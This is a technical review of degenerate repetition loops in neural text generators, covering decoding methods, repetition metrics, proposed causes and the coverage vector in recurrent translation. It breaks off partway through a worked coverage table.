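# Degenerate repetition in neural text generation: can coverage models or source grounding prevent it?

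## What degenerate repetition is and how text generators use a source

Degenerate repetition occurs when a text generator repeats words, phrases or sentences for no reason related to the task. It happens in machine translation, summarization, dialogue, document reading and speech recognition, and in open-ended writing by large language models. In the worst case, the generator doesn't stop until it reaches a length limit.

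*TLDR* (Jiang, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) shows a chatbot's answer to a friend's greeting. The reply contains "i've been out of town" four times, with "and got some old ideas on" before the last copy. The phrase is a sensible answer the first time. *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) includes a worse example, a translation from German. The source sentence reports that production reached 30 million pizzas in 1995. The English output mentions the United States three times and contains "has been in" three times, but does not mention pizzas. As part of an experiment, the researchers had mixed mispaired sentences into the model's training data.

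Newer models still repeat themselves. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) ran open models under default settings. On prompts for prose, Qwen3-4B never looped and Llama-3.1-8B looped in 7% of generations. On prompts for structured text, Qwen looped in 21% and Llama in 16%. These models have only 4 and 8 billion parameters, so the rates may not hold for the largest current systems. Rates also differ between model families. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026), 1.9% of DeepSeek's generations contained degenerate text, compared with 10.3% of Qwen's.

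### Over-translation, loops and legitimate repetition

Over-translation means translating a source word more often than needed. Tu, Lu and colleagues (2016), in *Modeling Coverage for Neural Machine Translation*, give a Chinese sentence about airports in which the system translated *guānbì* as "close(d)" twice and left out *bèipò*, "be forced to", which is an under-translation. Under-translation was the more common error in the human evaluation reported in *Modeling Past and Future for Neural Machine Translation* (2017), where four evaluators checked 100 translations from a recurrent system and found 8.8% of source words under-translated and 1.7% over-translated.

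A loop is a repetition that sustains itself, because each copy of a phrase makes the next copy more likely. It doesn't depend on a particular source word and may have no natural end. Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *DharmaOCR*, describe document-reading models that repeat a token or a short sequence and never emit the marker that ends the text. One request that triggers such a loop can nearly double the computing time and cost of a whole set of requests. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) distinguishes a tight loop, which repeats a short phrase verbatim, from list collapse, in which a numbered list continues but several entries have the same content. The paper uses "doom looping" only for a model that spends thousands of tokens rephrasing one uncertain fact.

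Some repetition belongs in the output because the source contains it. One German sentence in Raunak and colleagues' training data is "mjam" repeated four times, and its correct translation is "gobble" repeated four times. Speakers also repeat themselves, so the television captioning system in *CAST* (2026) treats a phrase as a possible loop only after six copies in a row, which preserves a speaker's "no no no". In a run of 100 programmes, its detector flagged 55 of 9,001 segments.

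A generator can also produce too few copies. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, built 1,440 audio clips in which a unit occurs an exact number of times, then divided the number of copies in the transcript by the true number. The 95th percentile of that ratio was 1.00 for the large-v3 version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer, and 18.3 for the smaller "turbo" version. However, a high percentile does not measure missing copies. On the synthetic repeats in *Repetition, Not Length* (2026), large-v3 transcribed about a quarter of the true number, and on 60 of 108 trials it returned no transcript. Suppressing repeated words to prevent loops would make this error more common.

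### How a generator chooses each word

A neural generator writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At step $t$ the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the source $x$ and all the tokens written so far:

$$P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

A decoding method then picks one token, which becomes part of the network's input at the next step. An accidental repetition therefore influences the network's later predictions.

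Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial outputs, extends each with every possible next token, and retains the extensions with the highest total probability. Sampling draws the next token at random in proportion to its probability. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. Most systems also exclude improbable tokens. Top-k sampling draws only from the *k* most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling, also called top-p, draws from the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least *p*.

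The decoding method has a large effect on repetition. In *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) had a transformer language model continue passages of human text with greedy decoding, and 43% of the word sequences in its continuations were repeats, against 0.5% in human writing. Beam search does not solve the problem in open-ended text. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) prompted GPT-2 Large with a story about unicorns and used beam search with 32 partial outputs, and the text ended up repeating the name of one Mexican university over and over. Sampling produces fewer loops. In *FOCUS & RePAIR*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) found loops in 26.6% of a Llama model's outputs with greedy decoding and 5.9% with nucleus sampling.

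Holtzman and colleagues distinguish open-ended generation from directed generation, in which the output is a transformation of an input, as in translation or summarization. Directed systems usually use beam search, since the input constrains the output. How strongly it does so in practice depends on how the network connects the two.

### Three ways for a source to reach the output

Neural translators of the mid-2010s were recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and carry a state vector forward. In the design of Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, an encoder turns the $J$ source words into vectors $h_1, \dots, h_J$. A decoder with state $s_{i-1}$ then produces output word $i$ with the help of three quantities:

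$$e_{ij} = a(s_{i-1}, h_j), \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_{k=1}^{J} \exp(e_{ik})}, \qquad c_i = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \alpha_{ij} h_j$$

The function $a$ is a small network that scores how well source position $j$ matches the current state. The middle formula, a softmax, converts the scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one. The vector $c_i$ is the weighted average of the source vectors and is used to predict the next word. Each output word has one attention distribution over the source, so we can add up the weight that a source word has received so far, but the formulas do not use this total. Past attention influences $e_{ij}$ only indirectly, through the state, so a source word can receive nearly all the attention at one step and again a few steps later.

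The transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced, has no recurrent state. It relies on a general attention formula:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Each row of $Q$ is a query from a position that needs information, and the rows of $K$ and $V$ are keys and values from the positions that supply it. The network takes the dot product of the query with every key, converts the results into weights that sum to one, and returns the weighted sum of the values. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of a key, keeps the dot products small enough for training to work well.

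Each decoder layer applies this formula in self-attention, which takes its keys and values from the output so far, and in cross-attention, which takes them from the encoded source. Both use several parallel copies of the mechanism, called heads, with separate learned parameters. The original model has 6 decoder layers with 8 cross-attention heads each, so it computes 48 cross-attention distributions for every output token, while the recurrent design computes one. The total attention that a source word has received therefore depends on which heads are counted.

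Cross-attention weights show where in the source a head reads, but not how much the source affects the prediction. The weights always sum to one at each step, even if the prediction hardly depends on the source. The layer adds the cross-attention result to a vector that already carries information from the text generated so far, and this addition can be small.

In a decoder-only model, the design of most large language models, there is no separate encoder and no cross-attention. A source of $m$ tokens and an output of $n$ tokens form a single sequence, and the model predicts every token from all those before it:

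$$P(x_{1:m+n}) = \prod_{i=1}^{m+n} P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

In a decoder-only model, self-attention handles both the source and the output, and each head divides a total weight of one among all their tokens. A head that spread its weight evenly over a 100-token source and 900 tokens of output would give the source a tenth. Real heads are far from even, but the architecture reserves no share for the source, so any weight a head puts on text that already repeats leaves less for the source.

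### Measuring repetition

Most measures of repetition count n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words or tokens. The distinct n-gram ratio is the number of different n-grams in a text divided by the total number. The repeated n-gram rate is one minus that ratio.

Take a text that consists only of three copies of "i've been out of town". It has 15 words and so 14 bigrams, or pairs of neighbouring words. Only five of them differ: "i've been", "been out", "out of", "of town" and, at each join, "town i've". The distinct-bigram ratio is 5/14, or 0.36. Ten copies would give 5/49, or 0.10. The chatbot's full reply, with its interruption, has 12 different bigrams out of 25 and scores 0.48. (Jiang and colleagues divide by the number of words minus *n*, which is one less than the number of n-grams. The difference matters only in short texts.)

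A repetition rate computed over a whole long output can miss a loop at the end if the beginning is normal. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) therefore computes the repeated 4-gram rate in windows of 32 words, and its criterion for repetition is a rate of 0.30 in two consecutive windows. Lee and colleagues instead measure the share of a text taken up by its most frequent n-gram. They call this share "coverage", which is unrelated to coverage of a source.

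The text compression ratio is the size of a text divided by its compressed size. Compression programs such as gzip store a repeated string as a short reference to its earlier occurrence, so text that loops has a very high ratio. The Whisper decoding procedure in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022) transcribes a segment again at a higher temperature when the ratio exceeds 2.4.

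These measures ignore the source, so they penalize legitimate repetition. The correct translation "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble" has one distinct bigram out of three, a ratio of 0.33, and so scores worse than the chatbot's reply. Raunak and colleagues correct for this in their automatic detector, which flags a translation only if its most frequent n-gram occurs more often, by a set margin, than the most frequent n-gram in the source.

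Translation and summarization research has mostly relied on two other scores, which compare the output with a human reference text. BLEU, the usual score in translation, measures what share of the output's n-grams, from single words to four-word sequences, also occur in the reference. It credits an n-gram no more times than the reference contains it, and it penalizes outputs that are too short. ROUGE, the usual score in summarization, measures how much of the reference the output recovers. In its pure recall form, it does not penalize a summary that covers the reference and then repeats itself.

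BLEU is an imperfect measure of a single sentence's quality. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics* (2019) lists bad translations with undeservedly high scores, including some in which repeated long phrases inflated the score. Averaging is a larger problem because it can hide rare loops. The two document-reading models of Cardoso and colleagues have average quality scores of 0.925 and 0.911 and loop on 0.40% and 0.20% of outputs, respectively. The first model has the higher average even though it loops twice as often. Even if every loop scored zero, loops would lower its average by less than 0.004, about a quarter of the gap between the two models.

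An average score can also stay high when a model fails on particular inputs. One translation model in Raunak and colleagues' study produced repeating output on 76% of 21 sentences that had been mispaired in its training data. On the ordinary test set it scored 34.03 BLEU, slightly above the 33.65 of a model with clean training data. Lee and colleagues found that pruning, the removal of parts of a model to save computation, raised the greedy loop rate from 26.6% to about 63%. They note that perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts human text, can likewise stay largely unchanged when this happens.

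Error rates in speech recognition have no upper limit, so a few loops can dominate an average error rate while they barely move an average BLEU score. In *Phoneme-identity depth profiles do not reliably predict LoRA placement for dysarthric ASR* (2026), a small Whisper model initially had a character error rate of 103.57% on recordings of people with a speech disorder. The clips lasted 2.4 seconds on average, but greedy decoding could produce up to 200 tokens, and every looped character counted as an error. Repetition controls, beam search and a tighter length limit cut the rate by 26 percentage points.

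### Two proposed cures

One proposal is to keep a record of which parts of the source the generator has already used. Phrase-based translation systems, which preceded neural ones, kept a strict record. As Tu and colleagues describe it, such a system starts with every source word marked untranslated, changes the mark once it translates the word, never translates that word again, and finishes when no untranslated words remain. This rule makes over-translation and omission impossible. For neural translators, they proposed a softer record, the coverage vector, which accumulates attention. Its usefulness depends on whether attention shows which source words the generator is translating. This is reasonable to assume for the doubled "close(d)" but doubtful for the pizza sentence, whose output corresponds to nothing in the source.

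The other proposal is to strengthen source grounding, making the output depend more on the source and less on the text generated so far. Part of its appeal comes from an experiment by Riley and Chiang (2022), in *A Continuum of Generation Tasks for Investigating Length Bias and Degenerate Repetition*. They trained the same transformer translation model repeatedly, cutting every source sentence to a fixed percentage of its length, from 100% to 0% in steps of ten, and leaving the target sentences whole. With full sources, beam search outputs were about as free of repetition as the human references. Repetition grew steadily as the sources shrank, and was obvious at 10%. Random samples from the same models did not have this excess repetition, so the problem was in the most probable outputs.

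The experiment varied how much information the source contained. The pizza translator received the complete sentence and still looped. When a generator already has the complete source, stronger grounding can help only if the loop arises because the network fails to use a source that it could have used.

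## How repetition loops start and sustain themselves

A repetition loop starts when the decoding method picks a likely phrase. The network then copies that phrase from the text it has just written, and each copy makes the next one more probable. Researchers have mostly studied this process in open-ended text, and they disagree about its underlying cause. Different researchers attribute it to the decoding method, the training data, a lack of knowledge, or particular parts of the network.

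### A likely phrase and its first copies

Holtzman and colleagues trace the problem to the goal of greedy and beam search, which is to find the most probable output. That goal makes sense only if a good model gives good text the highest probability, which is false for long texts. The probability of successive words in human writing swings between high and low, while beam search output stays at a high probability and repeats itself. A more thorough search doesn't help. On the unicorn prompt, beam search that kept 64 or more partial outputs stopped immediately, because GPT-2 gave an empty continuation a better score than any text.

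They also found that a phrase becomes more probable each time it is repeated. This was true of the vast majority of phrases they tested, whatever their length, and even of phrases assembled at random.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured this self-reinforcement in detail. Given the text "I love oranges. I love", how much more probable is "oranges" than it was after the first "I love"? They took 1,000 sentences each from Wikipedia and from books, along with 1,000 strings of random tokens, and repeated each one 100 times. They fed these passages to a transformer language model with 750 million parameters and recorded the probability of every token in every copy. If $x_{n,l}$ is token $l$ in the $n$-th repetition of a sentence with $L$ tokens, and $x_{0,l}$ is the same token in the original, then the share of tokens whose probability has increased is

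$$\mathrm{IP}_n = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \mathbb{1}\big[P(x_{n,l} \mid \text{preceding text}) > P(x_{0,l} \mid \text{preceding text})\big]$$

averaged over all the sentences. The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ counts 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise.

$\mathrm{IP}_1$ was above 90% in all three collections, including the random strings, so in most cases one earlier occurrence of a sentence made a second more likely. A higher probability doesn't guarantee a copy, because greedy decoding picks a token only if it is the model's top choice. The share of tokens that had become the top choice grew with the number of copies, as did the average probability, until both levelled off.

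Sentences that were probable from the start reached this ceiling after fewer copies. Greedy decoding writes such sentences, so its output is especially prone to loops. Sampling helps because it produces less probable sentences and sometimes breaks off a copy by chance.

Speech models show the same effect. In *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations*, researchers inserted the word "purple" into the context of two conversational models that had not encountered it before and counted how often the models repeated it over the next 20 seconds. Both models repeated the word more when it was inserted more times.

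The feedback can also occur before a model chooses any words. A continuous diffusion language model starts from noise and refines a whole passage over many steps, choosing its words only at the end. *A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies models in which each step receives the previous step's estimate of the finished text. Strengthening this input increased repetition, and a model trained without it produced almost none. These models wrote without a prompt, so the experiment doesn't show whether a source text would have weakened the feedback.

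### Training a model against self-reinforcement

If self-reinforcement drives loops, training a model to do the opposite should reduce them. Xu and colleagues tested this with a method they call DITTO. They built artificial passages by repeating one sentence many times, and fine-tuned the model on them with the following loss for each repeated token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{n,l} = -\log\big(1 - \left|P(x_{n,l}) - \lambda\, P(x_{n-1,l})\right|\big)$$

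The loss is smallest when a token's probability is $\lambda$ times its probability in the previous copy. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the target probability halves with every repetition. Half of the training updates used this loss and half used ordinary text, so that the model could still learn useful repetition, such as repeating names in a long article.

On open-ended text with greedy decoding, DITTO reduced the repeated 4-gram rate from 44.2% to 22.0% and the share of repeated sentences from 14.5% to 2.9%. Human text had rates of 1.1% and 0.01%. Perplexity improved slightly, from 25.7 to 24.3. In the repeated-sentence test, the probability of a copy now dropped quickly as copies accumulated, but it still rose in models trained with two rival methods. One of these was the unlikelihood training of Welleck and colleagues, which lowers the probability of words that have already appeared. Its strongest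 version reduced 4-gram repetition further than DITTO, to 7.6%, but the text it produced usually had little to do with the prompt.

The evidence from summarization is much weaker. DITTO raised a news summarizer's ROUGE-1 score from 44.11 to 44.41, but the decoder also used trigram blocking, which forbids repeating any three-word sequence, and the researchers reported no repetition rates for this task. The result therefore doesn't show whether the training prevents loops when the model has a source text. The best $\lambda$ for summaries was 0.9, a much milder penalty, and the researchers suspect that repetition is less severe when the task leaves the model less freedom.

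### Repetition in the training data

Human writers almost never write the same sentence twice in a row. Such repeats make up about 0.02% of sentences in the Wikipedia data that Xu and colleagues used. Writers do repeat words and short phrases, though, and Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Repetition In Repetition Out* that models learn to loop from this ordinary repetition.

In one study, researchers sorted the texts in each of five data sets by their share of repeated bigrams, split each data set into six equal shards, and trained a GPT-2 model on each shard. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetition, at more than ten times the rate in their training data.

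Repetitive texts may differ from other texts in ways besides repetition, so the researchers also ran a more direct test called repetition dropout. During training, they randomly blocked the model's attention to n-grams that occurred more than once in a passage. The words remained in the text, but the model often couldn't use one copy to predict another. For a control model, they blocked the same number of randomly chosen tokens. On Wikipedia text, the repeated bigram rate under greedy decoding was 47.1% with ordinary training, 38.3% for the control and 9.8% with repetition dropout. The rate in human text was 3.6%. The ordering was the same for legal documents and web pages.

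This is strong evidence that loops depend on something the model learns from repetition. It is less clear that the cause should be called "the data", because the texts were the same in every condition and the intervention removed opportunities to learn copying.

Copying is also useful, which explains why models learn it. Li and colleagues examined 300 repeated bigrams and found that nearly half were grammatical, such as repeated articles and conjunctions. About a quarter recurred because the language has few ways to express something, and another quarter were related to the topic of the text. Hiding the earlier occurrence barely changed the model's predictions for the first two groups, but it noticeably lowered the probability of topic words. A model that can't look back for these words predicts human text less well, and perplexity rose from 22.0 to 28.3 with repetition dropout.

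They argue that several other remedies work only because they also penalize repetition during training. On this view, self-reinforcement is a by-product of learning from repetitive data. In their test, DITTO cut the repeated 4-gram rate only from 32.6% to 28.3%, whereas Xu and colleagues had halved it. The two groups used different models and prompt lengths, so DITTO's benefit may depend heavily on the setup.

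Larger models of that period looped less, although among Meta's OPT models repetition fell sharply only up to 6.7 billion parameters and much more slowly after that. Instruction tuning, which trains a model on pairs of requests and answers, had a larger effect, but the effect depended on the data. The repeated bigram rate of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 fell from 47.8% to 15.1% after tuning on a data set with little repetition, but rose to 54.1% when the model was instead tuned on more repetitive pairs made from Wikipedia text.

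### Repetition as a fallback under uncertainty

In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) propose that models fall back on repetition when they don't know how to continue. Text that has already appeared is at least plausible in the context.

In one study, researchers made language models run out of correct answers by asking for more facts than exist. One prompt began a list of "25 colors" in the Olympic rings, which have five. The researchers labelled each of the 25 answers as correct, invented or a repetition of an earlier answer. Small models mostly repeated themselves. Models that were larger, trained longer or instruction-tuned repeated less and invented more. When the questions concerned people who don't exist, the share of invented answers rose from about 15% in models with fewer than a billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones.

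Within a single list, a model with 12 billion parameters almost always gave correct answers first, then invented ones, and finally repeated itself. This suggests that a loop often begins when the model has run out of both knowledge and plausible inventions.

Requiring 25 answers is artificial, but the pattern persisted when the researchers removed the number from the prompt and let the models stop at any point. As model size grew, repeated answers fell from 16.4 to 9.7 and invented answers rose from 2.9 to 6.2. Sampling at a higher temperature also replaced some of the repetition with invented answers. When evaluating any cure, a falling repetition rate can therefore hide a rise in errors that are harder to notice.

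### How the network copies

The best-known copying mechanism is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses the sequence A B C A B as an example. The model has to predict the next token, and the pattern suggests C. This takes two heads in different layers:

1. A head in an earlier layer adds to each position some information about the token before it. The position of C now carries a trace of B.
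2. At the second B, the induction head searches for a position that carries a trace of B. It finds C and raises the probability of C as the next token.

If C follows, the same two heads can use it to predict A, then B, and so on. Each completed copy also adds another position that matches the search, which may be one reason the probability keeps rising.

This account is well supported in small attention-only models, but larger networks are more complicated. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025), disabling the 3% of heads with the highest induction scores when repetition began sharply reduced it, but disabling more heads brought it back. Induction heads therefore contribute to loops, but other heads can produce them too.

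*Repetition Neurons* (2024) identified individual neurons linked to repetition and artificially activated them, from the 51st generated token onward, in texts that had not been repetitive. This caused more repetition than activating randomly chosen neurons. However, the random neurons also caused a good deal of repetition, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the network. According to the survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), neurons in the middle layers detect a repeated pattern and those in higher layers amplify the copying.

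*Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) reports similar experiments on features, which are patterns of internal activity rather than single neurons. Activating repetition features affected GPT-2 Small the most. The larger Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B were more resistant. Deactivating the features helped most when the model was already repeating itself.

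Accidental repetition loops may not use the same parts of the network as deliberate copying. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) gave Pythia models the first 50 characters of 16,000 human sentences, and 82% of the greedy continuations ended up repeating. They then wrote prompts that already contained the repeated phrase twice, so that the model would produce the same output by copying an obvious pattern. In a 1.4-billion-parameter model, two attention heads supported the repetition in both conditions. In the accidental loops, however, these heads reached full strength only around the second cycle, and many other heads also contributed to some degree. This suggests that something else starts the loop, and that the copying heads contribute once there is a pattern to copy.

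### Loops in reasoning models

Instruction-tuned models of 2024 and 2025 looped fairly little. Severe looping then returned with reasoning models, which write a long chain of intermediate steps before answering.

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave competition mathematics problems to open models and counted a response as a loop if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, instruction-tuned versions of Phi-4 and of a Qwen mathematics model barely looped, but the corresponding reasoning models looped often. In two other model families, the instruction-tuned models also looped, though less than the reasoning models.

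Many of these reasoning models are students trained on the written reasoning of a larger teacher model. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 4%. A perfect copy of the teacher would loop no more than the teacher does, so the difference must come from what the student failed to learn. The student also looped more on harder problems, in 51% of responses to the hardest and 13% of responses to the easiest.

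One explanation is that moving forward can be harder to predict than starting over. Suppose that, at some point, the training examples move forward 70% of the time and start over 30% of the time. There are five possible ways forward, and the student model can't tell which one is correct. The best it can do in training is to split the 70% evenly, which gives each option 14%. Starting over still has 30%, so greedy decoding starts over every time.

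To check this, they trained a small transformer to find paths through graphs with this structure. With greedy decoding, it went back and forth between the start and the fork and reached the goal only 5% of the time, compared with the 20% chance of picking the right branch at random. On graphs with shorter paths, where the right branch was easier to learn, the loops disappeared.

In another of their experiments, a very small amount of repetitive training data was enough to produce self-reinforcement. In the standard version of the task, the probability of starting over stayed roughly constant no matter how often the model had already done so. When one training example in a thousand consisted only of such a loop, that probability climbed towards 1 as the loop continued. A higher temperature reduced the looping but did not correct the learning error. In a version of the task whose training examples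 also explored wrong branches, the model at temperature 1 needed 67 steps on average, compared with 25 for a perfect learner.

*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces 700 problems designed to cause loops, including long divisions and logical paradoxes. It distinguishes numerical loops, which repeat digits, from statement loops, which repeat sentences. Numerical loops were common in all types of open model. Statement loops occurred in at most 3% of responses from instruction-tuned models, but in 4% to 45% of responses from reasoning models. Commercial models looped less often. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025 and since replaced, looped on about 5% of the problems when they reasoned first, and not at all on a standard mathematics test.

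Pipis and colleagues found less looping in larger models of the same family, while Duan and colleagues found no clear relationship with size. In Duan's tests, Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters looped on 29%, 27% and 31% of problems. Those problems relied unusually heavily on long calculations, which might affect models of every size.

Their analysis of how a loop develops is more relevant to fixing the problem. Models usually repeated the same ideas in different words before they began repeating themselves word for word. A detector trained on the model's internal states flagged the verbatim loop about 1,500 tokens before it began. It caught roughly 64% to 76% of loops, depending on the model, but also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal responses.

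The model examined most closely attended mainly to the most recent 128 tokens and to the first few tokens of the sequence, which attract attention almost regardless of their content. Once those 128 tokens consisted entirely of copies of the same sentence, the model attended mainly to its own repeated text.

### Competing causes and stages of one process

Some of these explanations conflict. If repetition in the training data were the only cause, models of similar size trained on the same data should behave alike. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, compared 17 models by starting each from two random tokens and repeatedly choosing the most probable next token given only the last two. The score is the share of 96 starts that end in a single token repeating forever.

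The share was 43% for Pythia-160M and 5% for GPT-Neo-125M, two transformers of nearly the same size trained on the same text collection, the Pile. In both families the sequences often led to a newline, but a newline led to another newline only in the Pythia models.

This suggests that something besides the data and the size matters, perhaps the training procedure. It doesn't refute Li and colleagues, who changed what the model could learn and observed the effect. The test is also far from normal use. Adding nine tokens of context can change the result substantially, and Vera Zúñiga did not check whether the test predicts loops in generated text.

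Xu and colleagues describe a model that becomes overconfident in its own context, while Ivgi and colleagues describe one that lacks knowledge. These accounts are compatible, because a model can be uncertain about the answer and still give one particular token a high probability. At the fork in the graph, for example, the student doesn't know which way is forward, so starting over becomes its most probable move. Mahaut and Franzon's finding that accidental loops had high probabilities from the first cycle therefore doesn't rule out a lack of knowledge, though it may seem to favour overconfidence.

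The remaining explanations fit together fairly well as stages. Training on text with useful repetition teaches a network to copy. A hard step, or a question the network can't answer, then makes earlier text the most probable continuation, and greedy decoding selects it. After a copy or two, the copying heads respond to the new pattern, and attention to recent tokens keeps the loop going. The evidence for this order is strongest for the first and last stages and weaker for what causes the first copy, which may well differ between tasks.

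Whether a loop is starting or continuing matters for coverage models, because a coverage vector does not record which phrases the output has repeated. If a loop continues because the decoder takes its own earlier copies of a phrase as input, even a perfect record of the source does not remove that cause.

Coverage could still help prevent a loop from starting. With a record of what it has already translated, the decoder might move on to the rest of the sentence instead of repeating itself. Stronger source grounding could help in the same way, and it might also weaken a loop that has already started if it makes the next word depend less on the output so far.

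These ideas lead to different predictions for translation and summarization, which have a source to track. If the output's own history drives loops, coverage should reduce how often a system translates words twice but do little about a phrase that has already repeated several times, and the source should have little influence on the output during a loop. If loops mainly come from the model losing its place in the source, coverage should reduce both kinds of error. Most of the experiments described here used models without a source, so they can't show which explanation is right.

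## The coverage vector in recurrent translation

Phrase-based systems kept a strict record of which source words they had translated, which made endless repetition impossible. Recurrent translators had nothing comparable until 2016, when Tu and colleagues proposed the coverage vector as a substitute.

### Hard coverage in phrase-based translation

A phrase-based system uses a table of scored phrase pairs, such as "ernst" and "seriously". The decoder in *Statistical Phrase-Based Translation* (Koehn, Och and Marcu, 2003) writes the English sentence from left to right. At each step it selects a run of untranslated source words, appends an English phrase for them, and marks those words as translated. It keeps many partial translations at once, grouped by the number of source words translated, and drops the weakest in each group. The output is the most probable translation in which every source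 word is marked.

Collins (2013), in *Phrase-Based Translation Models*, states the rule formally. A translation is a sequence of phrases $p_1, \dots, p_L$, where $p_k$ translates the source words from position $s(p_k)$ to position $t(p_k)$. The number of times it translates source word $i$ is

$$y(i) = \sum_{k=1}^{L} \big[\!\big[\, s(p_k) \le i \le t(p_k) \,\big]\!\big]$$

where the double brackets equal 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A valid translation must have $y(i) = 1$ for every source word.

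To translate the German sentence "wir müssen auch diese kritik ernst nehmen", the decoder first translates words 1 to 3 as "we must also", then word 7 as "take", then words 4 and 5 as "this criticism". Its record of translated words is then the bit string 1111101. The only zero is at position 6, so the next phrase has to translate "ernst". Once the decoder adds "seriously", every bit is 1 and the sentence is complete.

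This record guarantees that decoding ends. Each phrase changes at least one 0 to a 1 and can't use a source word whose bit is already 1, so a seven-word sentence takes at most seven phrases. Phrase-based systems also lack the self-reinforcement that drives neural loops. Their language model estimates each word's probability from the two words before it, and these estimates stay fixed during decoding, so earlier copies of a phrase don't make another copy more likely.

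However, a marked word does not always have a translation in the output. Collins's rules for building the table require only one link between a source word and an English word in each phrase pair, so a pair can contain another source word with no English counterpart, which the decoder still marks as translated. A single source word can also produce several English words if they belong to one phrase. *Incorporating Structural Alignment Biases into an Attentional Neural Translation Model* (Cohn, Hoang and colleagues, 2016) includes the Estonian word *nõukoguga*, which means "with the council". A phrase-based system can write all three English words in one step and mark the source word once.

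### What attention-based translators lost

A recurrent translator with attention writes one word at a time and keeps no record of which source words it has translated. It stops only when the network predicts the end-of-sentence marker. The decoder can therefore leave part of the source untranslated or return to a source word it has already translated.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2016) show a case of the second error in *Implicit Distortion and Fertility Models for Attention-based Encoder-Decoder NMT Model*. Their Chinese-English system wrote "the organization of europe and the organization of cooperation in europe", and its attention stayed on the same source position for several consecutive words. They attribute the repetition to the lack of a model of how many words each source word should produce. Repetition could also cause the attention to stay in place, because the attention score depends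 on the decoder's state, which depends on the words already written.

Restoring the old marks would not work well, because attention has no point at which a source word is finished. The softmax gives every source word a positive weight at every step, so each one contributes at least a little to every output word. This overlap can be useful. In an example from Bahdanau and colleagues, the network translates "the man" as "l'homme" and has to consider "man" before translating it, in order to choose between *le*, *la*, *les* and *l'*. A rule that closed each source word after one use would interfere with this.

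### Adding up the attention

Tu and colleagues instead record to what degree the decoder has translated each source word. Each source position $j$ has a record $C_{i,j}$, which starts at zero and changes after every output word $i$:

$$C_{i,j} = g_{\text{update}}\big(C_{i-1,j},\; \alpha_{i,j},\; \Phi(h_j),\; \Psi\big)$$

The inputs are the source position's previous record, the attention weight it has just received, a quantity $\Phi(h_j)$ that depends on the source word, and any further information $\Psi$, such as the decoder's state. The records for all source positions form the coverage vector.

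In what they call the linguistic version, each record is a single number, the total attention so far divided by a quantity $\Phi_j$:

$$C_{i,j} = \frac{\alpha_{1,j} + \alpha_{2,j} + \dots + \alpha_{i,j}}{\Phi_j}$$

Here $\Phi_j$ is the fertility of source word $j$, the number of output words it is expected to produce. The idea comes from the word-based translation models that IBM researchers developed in the early 1990s. Fertility varies widely between words. In the airport sentence from Tu and colleagues' paper, *jīchǎng* becomes one word, "airports", while *bèipò* becomes three, "were forced to". If every fertility were 1, the record for *bèipò* could reach 1 after "were", and the word would look fully translated two words too early.

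Ideally, $\Phi_j$ would equal the total attention that the word receives by the end of the translation, but that total is unknown while the decoder is still writing. The model therefore predicts it from the source:

$$\Phi_j = N \cdot \sigma(U_f h_j)$$

Here $\sigma$ gives a value between 0 and 1, $U_f$ is a set of learned weights, and $N$ is a fixed maximum, which Tu and colleagues set to 2. The encoder's vector $h_j$ reflects the rest of the sentence as well as word $j$, so the same word can have different fertilities in different sentences. The predicted fertility doesn't depend on the output, so the system computes it once, before decoding starts. The maximum of 2 is too low for a word like *bèipò*, whose record would end at 1.5 or more if the decoder attended only to it while producing each of its three output words.

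Suppose the source has three words and the decoder has written two output words:

| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention at step 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Attention at step 2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Coverage if every fertility is 1 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Coverage if word 1 has fertility 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

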